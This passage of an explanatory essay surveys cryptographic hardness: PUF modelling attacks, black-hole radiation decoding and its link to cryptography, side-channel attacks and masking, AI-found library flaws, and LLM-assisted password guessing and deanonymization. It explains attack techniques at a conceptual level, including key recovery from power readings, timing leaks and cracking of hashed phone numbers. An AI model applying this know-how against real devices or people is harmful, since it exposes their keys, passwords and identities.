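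*Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) recommends that designers report how many pairs an attack needs as well as its accuracy, since attacks on two designs can reach the same accuracy with very different numbers of pairs. It still treats modelling attacks as a central threat, and notes that neural networks have learned harder arbiter designs from fewer pairs than earlier attacks needed. A limit on the number of questions a chip will answer therefore has to allow for future attacks that need fewer pairs.

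Two other types of PUF avoid the problem. A *weak* PUF has only one or a few fixed challenges and keeps its responses inside the device, usually as a secret key for an ordinary cipher. The attacker has no challenge-response pairs to learn from, though she may still try to probe the circuit. A *controlled* PUF hashes its responses before releasing them. According to Rührmair and colleagues, this stops modelling attacks by anyone who can't tap the signals inside, provided the hash function is secure. In both cases, the hardness comes from a designed cipher or hash, and the physical object supplies only the randomness.

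The delays in an arbiter chip come from the arrangement of an enormous number of atoms, and nobody could calculate them from first principles or reproduce them in a second chip. But the atoms affect the chip's responses only through 65 sums, which are easy to find, so an attacker can predict the responses without doing either.

### What a black hole's radiation contains

Stephen Hawking predicted in 1974 that black holes emit faint radiation and slowly evaporate. His calculation suggested that the radiation was featureless heat, regardless of what had fallen in. But if, as most physicists believe, black holes never merge two different states into one, the complete radiation must still contain the information about what fell in.

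This information lies in *entanglement*, a quantum connection between particles. Each of two fully entangled qubits looks random on its own, but measurements of one match corresponding measurements of the other. A qubit that is fully entangled with one partner can't be entangled with anything else.

In the standard account, each particle that leaves a black hole is at first entangled with the hole, so the radiation alone looks random. Around halfway through the evaporation, at the Page time, the radiation begins to contain more qubits than what remains of the hole. From then on, everything still in the hole is entangled with the radiation already outside. The next qubit to emerge therefore has a partner in the earlier radiation, spread across all of it. Decoding the radiation means performing an operation that collects this partner into a single qubit.

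In 2007 Patrick Hayden and John Preskill showed how soon a secret thrown into an old black hole could be recovered from the hole's radiation. Suppose someone throws a diary of *k* qubits into a hole that is past its Page time, while an observer holds all the radiation emitted so far. The hole mixes the diary with its other contents in a short time, a few milliseconds if it has the mass of the Sun. The observer then needs only slightly more than *k* new qubits of radiation to recover the diary. The earlier radiation works like the key of a one-time pad, since the new particles look random without it. Hayden and Preskill left open how long the decoding would take.

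### Harlow and Hayden's argument

The decoding time became important in 2012, when Ahmed Almheiri, Donald Marolf, Joseph Polchinski and James Sully described a paradox. General relativity predicts that someone who falls into a large black hole notices nothing special at its edge. This requires each outgoing qubit to be entangled with a partner just inside the edge. But a qubit that comes out after the Page time is already fully entangled with the earlier radiation. An observer could decode that radiation, check the outgoing qubit against it, and then jump in and check the same qubit against its partner inside. She would see a violation of quantum mechanics. The four physicists concluded that the edge might instead be a "firewall" that burns up anyone who crosses it.

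Harlow and Hayden (2013), in *Quantum Computation vs. Firewalls*, replied that Alice would run out of time. They began with a counting argument. A quantum computer builds every operation from gates that act on one or two qubits, and short sequences of gates can produce relatively few different operations. The possible operations on *n* qubits form a space with 2²ⁿ dimensions, and approximating a typical one takes roughly 2²ⁿ gates. Alice's operation only has to work on states that the hole can produce, which reduces the number of gates to about 2 to the power of the total number of qubits in the radiation and the remaining hole. The hole, however, evaporates in a time proportional to only about *n*^1.5.

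A black hole isn't a typical operation. It produced the radiation fairly quickly, so a short program probably exists for the forward process. Alice can't simply run that program backwards, because its gates act on every qubit, including the ones still inside the hole, which she can't reach. An observer trying to run a fire backwards without knowing the state of the surrounding air would have the same problem.

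Someone who waited for the black hole to evaporate completely would have all the qubits. Harlow and Hayden think that, in a perfectly clean environment, this observer could probably verify in polynomial time that no information had been lost. The claimed hardness therefore applies only while some of the qubits are missing. In the long run, someone who threw a document into a black hole to destroy it would be relying on the difficulty of catching every particle of the radiation.

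Harlow and Hayden also gave a reduction covering every short quantum program whose output resembles a black hole, an outgoing qubit and the hole's earlier radiation, with the qubit's partner hidden in the radiation. If one efficient method could extract the partner in all these cases, quantum computers could efficiently solve every problem in the class *quantum statistical zero-knowledge*. These are problems for which an all-powerful but untrusted expert can convince a questioner that the answer is yes without revealing anything else.

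One such problem is to determine whether a function gives every input a different output or gives each output to exactly two inputs. Even a quantum computer needs exponentially many runs to do this if it can only run the function and look at the results. The evidence that this class is hard includes some 20 years of failed attempts to find fast quantum algorithms for related problems, though Harlow and Hayden acknowledge that it is weaker than the evidence for P ≠ NP.

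### A black hole with the mass of the Sun

According to *The Firewall Paradox* (2014), a black hole of mass *M*, measured in the natural units of quantum gravity, evaporates in a time of order *M*³, while decoding takes a time of order e to the power *M*². Standard formulas give the following figures for a hole with the mass of the Sun.

| Quantity | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.5 × 10⁷⁷ bits |
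| Temperature | 6 × 10⁻⁸ K |
| Time to evaporate completely | 2 × 10⁶⁷ years |
| Evaporation time in Planck times (5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds each) | 10¹¹⁸ |
| Gates needed to decode, by Harlow and Hayden's count | 2 to the power 1.5 × 10⁷⁷ |

The last number has about 4.6 × 10⁷⁶ digits, while the number of Planck times in the hole's lifetime has 119. Even if Alice's computer performed one gate per Planck time, far faster than any known device could, she would finish a negligible part of the work before the hole disappeared. Using one such computer for every atom in the observable universe wouldn't help noticeably, since the number of atoms has only about 80 digits.

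Whether asymptotic hardness already applies at a given size matters for a 128-bit key but hardly matters for black holes, because even a one-milligram black hole would have an entropy of about 38,000 bits. If decoding takes exponential time, it is infeasible for any black hole large enough for present theories to describe.

### From radiation to cryptography

Under its assumption, Harlow and Hayden's reduction rules out a single efficient decoder that works for every conceivable black hole, but each particular hole could still have its own efficient decoder. In lecture notes from 2016, Scott Aaronson strengthened the result. Given any one-way function that resists quantum computers and never gives two inputs the same output, he constructed one kind of hole-like state that no efficient decoder can decode.

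Aaronson's second construction used the Goldreich-Levin hard-core bit, which also hid Alice's message in the factoring example, to try to prevent a decoder from finding even a partial match between the outgoing qubit and the radiation. But Brakerski (2022), in *Black-Hole Radiation Decoding is Quantum Cryptography*, points out that entangled qubits match under more than one kind of measurement. The construction hid the match for one kind but left it easy to find for another.

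Brakerski's own construction hides both. He starts with two entangled qubits, sends one out of the hole and garbles the other in one of four ways, chosen by two random bits. The radiation consists of the garbled qubit and a *commitment* to each random bit, which fixes the bit's value but conceals it from anyone with limited computing power. A decoder with unlimited power can recover the bits and undo the garbling, but to an efficient decoder the garbled qubit looks completely random.

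He also proved the converse, that radiation which is hard to decode would make cryptography possible. In his proof, a sender packs two ordinary bits into one qubit of an entangled pair, and whoever has both qubits can read the bits. Reading two bits packed into the outgoing qubit is exactly as hard as extracting its partner from the radiation. The proof then compares two sources. One outputs the outgoing qubit, the radiation and the two correct bits, while the other replaces the correct bits with random ones. An observer with unlimited computing power can tell the sources apart by decoding the radiation. An efficient observer who could tell them apart would learn something about the hidden bits, and so would partly decode the radiation too.

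Cryptographers call two such sources an *EFI pair*. Earlier work showed that EFI pairs exist if and only if several other quantum tools do, including commitments and protocols that let people compute a joint result without revealing their inputs. Brakerski also showed that radiation that is only mildly hard to decode is enough, because many copies can be combined into a fully hard problem. Yao's theorem is the analogous result for weakly one-way functions.

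The equivalence would not by itself support the security of AES or SHA-256. Brakerski cites a result that, in a model where all quantum computers have access to the same black box, EFI pairs could exist even though quantum computers can break all classical cryptography. Radiation might therefore be hard to decode even if classical one-way functions do not exist.

A general decoder for the black hole would be a breakthrough on problems that researchers had studied for reasons unrelated to gravity. Nobody had comparable evidence that the arbiter chip was hard to predict. Its supporters could point to its random delays and to the failure of the first attempts to model it, but no reduction showed that predicting its responses was at least as hard as a problem others had tried to solve.

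### Is the black hole argument physics?

The reductions apply to quantum programs in general, but a real black hole follows one particular set of laws that nobody fully knows. Those laws might contain a shortcut, as the arbiter chip did. Harlow and Hayden think this unlikely but say they cannot rigorously prove their conjecture. A theorem that some black-hole-like states are hard to decode does not show that real black holes produce them, just as a problem's NP-completeness does not show that a typical instance is hard.

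Another objection is that a limit on computing doesn't remove the paradox, because the entanglement that causes it exists whether or not Alice has time to check it. Harlow and Hayden respond that physicists had already accepted a similar principle, that a theory doesn't need to describe two things jointly if no single observer can reach both. They propose extending it to things that no single observer has time to compute. This extension is a substantial new assumption about physics, and the difficulty of the computation doesn't show that it's true.

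Critics have also looked for ways to give Alice more time. She might put the hole in a reflecting box so that it can't evaporate. Harlow and Hayden reply that over the immense times involved, random fluctuations would produce almost anything, including something that would destroy the box. An electrically charged hole appears to last forever, but they argue that it would break apart before she finished. Jonathan Oppenheim and William Unruh proposed in 2014 that Alice do the slow part of the calculation before the hole forms. This exploits a general weakness of arguments from computing time, since an attacker who helps to prepare a system can sometimes do the hard computation in advance.

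Brakerski presents his result as some justification for believing in cryptography, but warns against reading too much into it. The result depends on four assumptions: that current theories describe black holes correctly, that nature somehow prevents the firewall experiment from succeeding, that the simplified decoding problem captures the real one, and that the protection comes from decoding being hard for every efficient decoder. There is also a risk of circularity, because Harlow and Hayden assume that decoding is hard in order to avoid firewalls, while Brakerski assumes that there are no firewalls in order to conclude that decoding is hard, so neither argument can serve as independent evidence for the other.

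Experiments are unlikely to settle the matter soon. A black hole with the mass of the Sun is far colder than the 2.7 K background radiation that fills space, so it currently absorbs more energy than it emits. Nobody has detected Hawking radiation from any black hole in space. AES, by contrast, has withstood decades of direct attacks by people who had the complete design and could test their ideas on a laptop.

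Brakerski compares his argument to the older observation that scrambling an egg or breaking a glass is easy but seems intractable to reverse. The black hole case has a precise decoding problem, with a definite input, a test for success and a count of the steps. The egg has no such problem defined for it, so nobody can give a reduction.

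## Leaks from devices and faults in code

People trust AES because it has withstood attackers who saw only messages and ciphertexts. A chip running AES also draws current, emits radio waves and takes a measurable time to finish, and all of these can depend on the key. *Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011) explains that designers traditionally assumed devices expose only their specified inputs and outputs. A *side channel* is a physical effect of a computation, such as its timing or power use, that reveals intermediate values. An attacker who can measure one has more information than the function's output alone, so she can solve a much easier problem than inverting the function.

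### Sixteen small searches

An AES-128 key is 16 bytes long. At the start of encryption, the chip XORs each byte of the message with the matching byte of the key and looks up the result in a fixed, public table. Each value from the table depends on only one message byte and one key byte. Later rounds mix the bytes until every bit of the ciphertext depends on the whole key, so an attacker who has only the ciphertext must guess all 16 bytes together.

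Suppose she also has a reading that depends on one of those early values. She can test the 256 possible values of that key byte without knowing the other 15. Testing all 16 bytes this way takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of 2¹²⁸, which reduces the key's security from 128 bits to 12. Such a leak allows partial progress, which makes shredded handwriting easy to reassemble and which AES otherwise prevents.

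Longer keys add little protection. AES-256 has 32 key bytes, so the same attack takes about 8,192 guesses. The attack can also succeed when the readings don't fully determine each byte. If they leave four candidates for each of 16 bytes, about 4.3 billion keys remain, and an ordinary computer can try them all against a known ciphertext within minutes.

### Power, time, radio waves and memory

Transistors use energy when they switch, so a chip's power consumption depends partly on the data it handles. *Differential Power Analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, 1999) showed how to find secret keys in tamper-resistant devices from power measurements. A common simplified model, used in *Cumulant Expansion of Mutual Information for Quantifying Leakage of a Protected Secret* (2021), treats each reading as the number of 1s in a value plus random noise. For a random byte, the number of 1s provides only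 about 2.5 bits of information, so even a perfect reading leaves many candidates. With readings for several different messages, the attacker can calculate the readings expected for each of the 256 possible key bytes and find the only one that keeps fitting her measurements.

Timing can also reveal a secret piece by piece. A badly written program might check a password letter by letter and stop at the first mistake, so it takes slightly longer when more of the opening letters are right. An eight-letter password in lower case has about 209 billion possible values, but someone who can measure the delay needs at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses. Programmers can remove this leak by making the program always check every letter.

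Changing currents also produce radio waves. A small antenna held over one part of a chip picks up mostly the waves from that part, whereas a power reading combines activity across the whole chip. The antenna can therefore give a clearer signal of the value the attacker wants.

Computer memory can leak secrets because it can keep its contents after the power goes off. Each bit is a small electric charge that drains away over seconds, or much more slowly in the cold. In 2008 Alex Halderman and colleagues at Princeton reported that in cooled memory chips fewer than one percent of the bits typically faded in ten minutes, and they recovered disk-encryption keys from such chips. They could also correct faded bits, because AES software usually stores ten further keys calculated from the original, so the memory holds 176 bytes that all depend on the same 16. A thief may therefore be able to recover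 the disk key from a sleeping laptop, but if the laptop has been switched off for an hour at room temperature, she would have to break the cipher.

### How noise sets the number of readings

Most of what an instrument records has nothing to do with the key. The *signal-to-noise ratio* compares the variation caused by the secret value with all other variation. Averaging readings divides random noise by the square root of their number, so ten times as much noise requires a hundred times as many readings. *Attacking Masked Cryptographic Implementations* (2021) gives the equivalent rule for noise power, that doubling the number of readings has the same effect as doubling the signal-to-noise ratio.

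Shannon's theory of communication sets a lower limit on the number of measurements an attacker needs. One measurement with Gaussian noise provides at most ½ log₂(1 + SNR) bits of information, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. At a ratio of 1 to 100, this is about 0.007 bits, so learning an unknown key byte takes at least 1,115 measurements. At 1 to 50, it takes at least 560.

As with the overwritten disk, no AI could succeed with fewer measurements of the same quality. But a recording of one encryption contains thousands of measurements, and the byte may affect many of them. An attacker who uses more of the recording, or a better instrument, can succeed with fewer encryptions.

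### What deep learning has changed

Deep learning has mainly helped attackers use more of each recording. The attacker records a similar device whose keys she knows, trains a neural network to predict an intermediate byte of the cipher's computation from those recordings, and then runs the network on recordings from the target. Researchers often compare results on ASCAD, a public collection of recordings from a small 8-bit processor running AES-128. One version uses the same key throughout, and another varies it.

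In *A Simple Transformer Pipeline for Full-Key Side-Channel Attacks on Uncropped Datasets*, Gammell and Roy (2026) used a standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and changed only its input and output layers. The modified network usually identified the key from a single encryption. Their comparison includes two specialised networks, EstraNet (2024) and PART (2021). In *Machine Learning-Based AES Key Recovery via Side-Channel Analysis on the ASCAD Dataset*, Poudel and Rahimi (2025) tested a simpler network on short extracts.

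| Work | Readings for one key byte, same key | Readings for one key byte, varied keys |
|---|---|---|
| Gammell and Roy, 2026 | 1.004 | 1.000 |
| Poudel and Rahimi, 2025 | about 65 | – |
| EstraNet, 2024 | 13 | 5 |
| PART, 2021 | – | 8 |

The fractions are averages over many trials. Part of the improvement probably comes from the data rather than the network. Researchers used to cut each recording to about one percent of its length, keeping only the stretch where they expected a leak. Gammell and Roy gave their network the whole recording and used it to attack all 16 bytes at once. They warn that they did not match the comparisons for computing power or tuning, so the figures don't prove that their design is better.

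The attack needed little computing power, since training took less than three and a half hours on one graphics card. The conditions also favoured the attacker, who could practise with known keys. A noisier chip would require more readings, however good the network.

These results make older security ratings doubtful. A laboratory that tested the ASCAD processor with the 2025 network might have concluded that an attacker needs dozens of readings per key, when one was enough. Side-channel ratings, like bits of security, usually depend on the best known attack.

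### Traces that nobody expected

Designers can only guard against the side channels they know about. In 2023 Ben Nassi and colleagues recovered a signing key from a smartcard by filming the power light on the card reader with a security camera 16 metres away. The light's brightness varied slightly with the reader's power use. They also recovered a key from a phone by filming the power light on a pair of speakers that shared its USB hub. Few designers would have expected a speaker's light to leak a phone's key, though both attacks also relied on weaknesses in the cryptographic software that other researchers had already described.

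AI systems can now search for such channels. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, used language models to read documentation for Apple's iOS and suggest what an ordinary app might measure without asking for permission. Because the models sometimes invented features, a separate stage checked whether each proposed measurement existed, was available to such an app, and varied with what the user was doing. The system found 39 previously unreported ways to take measurements.

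With these and the known channels, it could tell which of 100 apps was open 98.1 percent of the time. When Xu and colleagues removed every channel known from earlier work, accuracy fell only to 95 percent, so closing the known leaks would have achieved little. The channels revealed the user's activity but no cryptographic keys. They also note that extending the search to physical signals such as power would need new instruments and new checks. Still, someone had to think of holding a lamp low over a notepad to show the dents, and a more capable AI could well be better than people at thinking of such methods.

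### Masking

*Masking* is the most widely studied defence. The chip splits each sensitive value into *d* random *shares* that XOR to the original, and it computes on the shares without putting them together. For example, to hide the byte 10110010 in two shares, the chip might pick 01101100 at random as the first share and XOR it with the original byte to get the second, 11011110. Either share alone is a random byte, like the ciphertext of a one-time pad. The chip picks new shares for every encryption, so averaging many readings of one share reveals nothing.

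An attacker must therefore combine readings of all the shares, which compounds their errors. Suppose one reading lets her guess any single bit of a share correctly with probability (1 + ε)/2. She guesses the secret bit by XORing her guesses for its *d* shares, which gives the right answer if she makes an even number of mistakes. If the errors are independent, this happens with probability (1 + εᵈ)/2. Detecting such a small advantage takes roughly (1/ε²)ᵈ readings.

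| Shares | Readings if each guess is right 55% of the time | Readings if each guess is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 100 million | 2.3 |
| 8 | 10¹⁶ | 5.4 |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, and a confident answer takes several times more readings. In the noisy case, a device performing a million encryptions per second would take over 300 years to produce the readings needed against eight shares. Multiplying two shared values takes about *d*² small operations, or 64 for eight shares. The attacker's work therefore grows exponentially while the honest user's grows only polynomially, as in a good cipher, but this protection comes from missing information and requires no hardness assumption. In *Prouff & Rivain’s Security Proof of Masking, Revisited*, Masure simulated two to six shares and found that each extra share reduced the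 information in a reading by a constant factor. In *Prouff & Rivain’s Formal Security Proof of Masking, Revisited*, Masure and Standaert prove security directly for noisy readings, which they consider the most realistic model of an attacker.

The right-hand column shows what happens without enough noise. In ASCAD, for example, the processor used two shares to protect most of the key bytes, but Gammell and Roy still needed only about one reading. They trained their network to predict the combined value, and it learned from examples to use both shares.

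Masking also fails if the chip accidentally combines the shares. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Provably Sound Side Channel Analyses* (2021) describes a program that hides the key as *r* ⊕ key and another value *b* as *r* ⊕ *b*, where ⊕ means XOR and *r* is random. XORing these two masked values cancels *r* and leaves key ⊕ *b*, so the result doesn't depend on *r* even though *r* appears in the formula. Hardware can cause the same problem when one share overwrites another, since the power used then depends on which bits change.

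Software can check programs for such mistakes. *Formal Verification of Probing Security via Conditional Independence* (2026) describes a way to prove that an attacker who observes a limited number of intermediate values learns nothing she couldn't have simulated from an incomplete set of shares. The proof covers the values the program computes, but not whether the chip handles them independently.

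*Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (Krachenfels, Ganji and colleagues, 2020) shows that an attacker can exceed the assumed limit on how many values can be observed at once, using laser equipment that laboratories use to find faults in chips. The limit had seemed easy to justify because the most advanced commercial probing stations had only eight needles. Transistors that are switched on reflect laser light differently, so one image can show the contents of every register (a small store inside the chip) at a chosen moment. The attacker doesn't need to average measurements, and fresh random shares don't prevent the attack. The attacker's work then grows only in proportion to the number of shares.

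Krachenfels and colleagues extracted complete keys from masked AES circuits this way. When they didn't know which registers held the key, they took several images and gave the resulting constraints to a satisfiability solver. The attack requires possession of the chip, expensive equipment, and values that stay unchanged long enough to be imaged. The proofs about masking assumed that nobody could make so many observations at once, so the attack doesn't contradict them.

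### Ciphers designed to leak

Researchers in *leakage-resilient cryptography* assume that some information will escape and try to prove that a scheme remains secure anyway. An ordinary 128-bit key that leaked two new bits per encryption would be fully exposed after 64 encryptions. In 2008 Stefan Dziembowski and Krzysztof Pietrzak designed a cipher that keeps small leaks from adding up to the whole key by changing its internal state at every step. The attacker may learn any facts she likes about the part of the state in use, up to a fixed number of bits per step.

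Their proof assumes that only computation leaks, so data sitting unused in memory stays secret. Halderman's team showed in the same year that this is not always true, by reading data from the cooled memory chips while they were doing no computation. Other cryptographers then designed schemes that tolerate leaks from the whole memory, as long as the total leaked is well below the length of the key. If an attacker learns any 600 bits about a random 1,000-bit key, the key still has about 400 bits of min-entropy on average, which is plenty if the scheme can use it. But an attacker who reads nearly all of the memory exceeds the leakage limit of these schemes too.

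It is also hard to show that a real chip stays within the limit. A power recording may contain millions of bits, most of them irrelevant to the key, and engineers can only estimate how much of it is relevant. Unlike masking, these ciphers also need a hardness assumption.

### Faults in cryptographic software

A program can leak through side channels even if it computes everything correctly. Many programs also contain errors, and AI systems have become very good at finding them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reported that an Anthropic model had found weaknesses in the world's most popular cryptography libraries, which are collections of code that other programs rely on. The weaknesses affected TLS, which protects web traffic, SSH, which people use to log in to remote machines, and AES-GCM, a standard way of encrypting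 data with AES. All of them came from oversights in the code, not from flaws in the algorithms. Some would let an attacker forge the certificates that identify websites, or decrypt messages.

Carlini and colleagues work for the company that makes the model, and they withheld most details because the flaws were still unpatched. They published hashes of their reports so they could show later that they already had the findings. Unlike the paper title that Hoskinson hashed, a vulnerability report is too long and technical for anyone to guess its exact text. One of the flaws, which allowed attackers to bypass certificate checks, became public the same day.

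Better independent evidence comes from OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet uses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws* (2026), an AI system from the company AISLE found all 12 flaws that OpenSSL fixed in a January 2026 release. Some dated from 1998. The OpenSSL Foundation confirmed the findings and praised the reports.

But few of these flaws would have revealed a secret. TechRadar's *One job where AI stepping up isn't such a problem* describes most of them as causing crashes or memory errors. One weakened a particular mode of encryption on some hardware, and another silently cut off data when handling signatures. The most serious could, in some circumstances, have let an attacker run code on the machine, which might have exposed the keys. A count of flaws in a cryptographic library therefore overstates the number of ways to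 read encrypted messages.

An attacker doesn't need a flaw in the cryptographic code if she can take over the computer that runs it. In November, Markovic (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* that an OpenAI system had produced 948 working root exploits for the core of the Linux operating system in one run costing $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. A root exploit gives an attacker full control of a machine, including the keys in its memory. The system also wrote a patch for each flaw it exploited.

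### Would a capable AI go round the mathematics?

Schneier's *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* (June 2026) contrasts the mathematics of encryption, where each extra bit of key favours the defender, with computer security, which has no such built-in advantage. New attacks and defences follow each other quickly, the balance can change overnight, and Schneier calls the defences "inherently very fragile". Encryption depends on software, hardware and the people who configure and operate them, and any of these can fail.

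Many people conclude that a very capable AI would bypass the mathematics. Prices support this view, since nobody can afford an exhaustive search for an AES key, whereas a working attack on Linux cost OpenAI about as much as a laptop. A stolen key also works as well as a calculated one.

But this argument has little bearing on what such an AI could do without access to the device. Side channels require measurements of the device while it uses the key, or soon afterwards, and an attack on software requires a connection to a machine that still holds the secret. An attacker with only an intercepted ciphertext has neither. In modern TLS, the two computers agree on temporary keys for each connection and normally delete them afterwards, so an attacker who breaks into a server next year will find no key to the traffic she recorded this year. To read that traffic, she has to break the cipher or the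 method the computers used to agree on a key.

Attacking devices or faulty code, rather than the underlying mathematics, yields secrets from one device at a time, and each intrusion risks discovery. Someone who could break the key agreement itself could secretly read every recorded conversation that had used it. Intelligence agencies with large stores of intercepted traffic would have good reason to want such a method even if they could already break into most computers.

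Defenders can use the same AI systems to repair code. OpenSSL directly incorporated AISLE's suggestions for five of the 12 flaws, and Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, after a period that "may be tumultuous". They also predict that AI will weaken defences that only make an attack tedious, while hard barriers will continue to matter. One of their examples of a hard barrier is loading the operating system at a random place in memory, which seems a weak example because their own model got past it by combining several flaws. A random 128-bit key is a much better example, provided it never leaves a well-protected device.

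AI is already affecting the mathematics of cryptography, despite a prediction that it would not. Schneier wrote in June that AI "isn't advancing cryptography". By late July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had reported flaws in algorithms themselves, rather than programming errors like those found earlier. On 5 December, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*, the two companies jointly disclosed mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, days after the US National Security Agency had warned of a "significant threat".

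An AI attacker will probably use whichever route to a secret is easiest. For a phone in daily use, this is likely to be a software flaw or a mistake by the owner. For a stolen chip, it may be a measurement of the chip's power consumption. If the owner of an encrypted archive has destroyed every copy of a randomly chosen key, and the device that used it is gone, the attacker has to break the cipher itself.

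## Secrets that can be guessed

The attacker has to break the cipher on that archive only because its key is random. If the owner had derived the key from a password she chose, the attacker could guess passwords instead of breaking the cipher. People choose many of their secrets or acquire them over their lives, and such a secret may have very few plausible values.

### Ranking candidates and checking them

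Suppose an attacker has the trace *f*(*x*) and can compute *f*. She goes through the possible secrets from most to least probable, computing the trace each would leave, until one matches the trace she has. She only runs *f* forwards, so it doesn't matter how hard *f* is to invert.

If the candidates have probabilities *p₁* ≥ *p₂* ≥ *p₃* and so on, the expected number of guesses is

*G* = 1 × *p₁* + 2 × *p₂* + 3 × *p₃* + …

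For *N* equally likely secrets, the expected number of guesses *G* is (*N* + 1)/2. A secret with *m* bits of min-entropy has *p₁* = 2⁻ᵐ, and no later candidate is more probable than the first, so *k* guesses succeed with a probability of at most *k* × 2⁻ᵐ. The expected number can be as misleading as ordinary entropy. For the earlier password with an even chance of being "0000", *G* is about 8.5 × 10³⁷, yet the first guess is right half the time, no matter how hard the function applied to the password is to invert.

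The attack needs a way to check guesses. A hash provides one because anybody can compute it, but good encryption doesn't. In the factoring example, Eve could guess that Alice's message was a 0, but she couldn't test her guess without the random number Alice had mixed in. Encryption can therefore hide a one-bit message that a plain hash would reveal immediately, provided the key and the sender's random choices are unpredictable.

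### Ten billion phone numbers

Suppose a company stores its customers' ten-digit phone numbers as SHA-256 hashes to make them anonymous. There are only 10¹⁰ possible numbers, or about 33 bits. An attacker who steals the file and can compute 10¹⁰ hashes per second, about the speed of one good graphics card, can try them all in a second. Even if the file has a million entries, she can check each hash against the whole list as she computes it, so she recovers every customer's number in that same second.

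If the company hashes each customer's number with a different random salt, an attacker has to start again for every entry and can't use a table prepared in advance. But the company needs the salt to check a number and normally stores it beside the hash, so an attacker who steals the hashes usually gets the salts too.

The company can also use a deliberately slow hash, which repeats its calculation many times or needs a lot of memory. Suppose this reduces the attacker's rate a millionfold, to 10,000 guesses per second. The table shows how long she would need to try every possible number.

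| How the company stores the numbers | One customer | A million customers |
|---|---|---|
| Fast hash, no salt | 1 second | 1 second |
| Fast hash, salted | 1 second | 12 days |
| Slow hash, no salt | 12 days | 12 days |
| Slow hash, salted | 12 days | 32,000 years |

A thousand such machines would reduce the last figure to 32 years. The slow hash adds 20 bits of security, but it also makes the company do more work on each check, so the company can't keep making the hash slower. Adding 20 bits to a random key would slow the attacker just as much, with almost no extra work for the user.

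Neither measure changes how the attacker ranks the candidates. If she already suspects that a number belongs to one of ten people, the slow hash delays her by a millisecond.

### A better model of the person

How hard a safe's six-digit code is to guess depends on what the guesser knows about its owner. Someone who knows nothing about him faces a million candidates, or 19.9 bits. If she learns that he used a date from the last 80 years, about 29,000 candidates remain, or 14.8 bits. If she has read his letters and can narrow the code to 20 dates that matter to him, 4.3 bits remain, assuming each date is equally likely.

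A hashed password loses protection in the same way, and an attacker who guesses it from its owner's habits hasn't refuted any hardness assumption.

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) describes two ways language models could help an attacker guess a password. They could collect facts about the victim, for instance from social media, and they could learn which passwords are most likely for a person with those characteristics. Older tools turn a name, a birthday or a hobby into a starting word list, whereas a trained model can rank whole passwords for that individual.

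### How well models guess passwords

In August 2025, Zou, An and Wang presented PassLLM, which adapts existing language models by training them on passwords (*Password Guessing Using Large Language Models*). They tested it on 11 collections of real passwords. Given personal information about each user, it guessed 12.5 to 31.6 percent of ordinary users' passwords within 100 tries and beat the best earlier method by 15 to 46 percent.

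A random four-digit PIN has 13.3 bits of min-entropy, and a hundred guesses at it would succeed one percent of the time. By the bound above, PassLLM's results imply that the passwords had, on average across users, at most 8 to 10 bits for an attacker with the same information. Many of these passwords were no doubt long enough to look much stronger than that.

A limit of 100 tries is realistic for a website that locks accounts after repeated failures. An attacker with a stolen file of hashes has no such limit, and *MoPE* (2025) gives 10¹² guesses as a typical number. The graphics card in the phone example would make that many guesses in 100 seconds, but with the slow hash it would need three years for each salted password.

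More guesses bring diminishing returns. *Multilingual AI-Driven Password Strength Estimation with Similarity-Based Detection* (2026) cites one earlier neural method that matched 51.8 percent of passwords with 10¹⁰ guesses, and another that matched 70 percent with 10¹⁵. The comparison is rough because the methods differ, but 30 percent of the passwords remained unmatched even with 100,000 times as many guesses.

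A password can be rare without being random, because a user who avoids the passwords on published lists may still follow a habit that a model can learn. In *MAYA* (2025), a benchmark for password-guessing models, two models trained on passwords guessed close to 40 and 50 percent of the rare ones. They were also the only models tested that kept a substantial success rate on passwords longer than eight characters.

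General knowledge of language isn't enough to guess passwords well. *When Intelligence Fails* (2025) gave language models profiles with details such as names, birthdates and hobbies, and found that models not trained on passwords guessed poorly. The profiles were synthetic, though, so the result is weak evidence about how well such models would guess real people's passwords.

A model of human choices can also help correct errors in a noisy measurement. In *Domain-Invariant and Language-Model-Assisted Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards* (2026), a program reconstructed 42.6 percent of sentences exactly from the sound of typing, and correcting its output with a language model raised this to 66.5 percent. The correction helped mainly with ordinary language and the kinds of passwords people choose, which the paper estimated at 28 to 34 bits. Random strings of letters and digits had 52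 to 75 bits. At 10¹⁰ guesses per second, an attacker could try every 34-bit possibility in under two seconds, but trying every 75-bit possibility would take about 120,000 years.

### Putting a name to a text

An anonymous author is one of about eight billion people, so the author's name has at most 33 bits of min-entropy, about as many as the phone number. A few ordinary facts can supply that much information. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, birth date and gender together single out 87 percent of Americans. The US has about 40,000 postcodes, so those three facts have over two billion possible combinations, several for every inhabitant. In a set of mobile phone records, four places and times were enough to single out 95 percent of the people.

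Those older attacks relied on structured data or a lot of manual work. Lermen and colleagues gave an AI agent with web search a summary of each of 338 people's posts on Hacker News, a technology forum, with names and links removed. The agent correctly identified 67 percent of the people, and 90 percent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

In a larger test, Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to a pool of 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Their system found 45.1 percent of the true matches while keeping wrong answers to one in a hundred. A method adapted from a well-known attack on Netflix ratings found 0.1 percent. The researchers caution that their subjects, who had publicly linked the two accounts themselves, were probably easier to identify than most people. They also think the models used clues that a skilled investigator would recognise,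 and that the main change is the cost.

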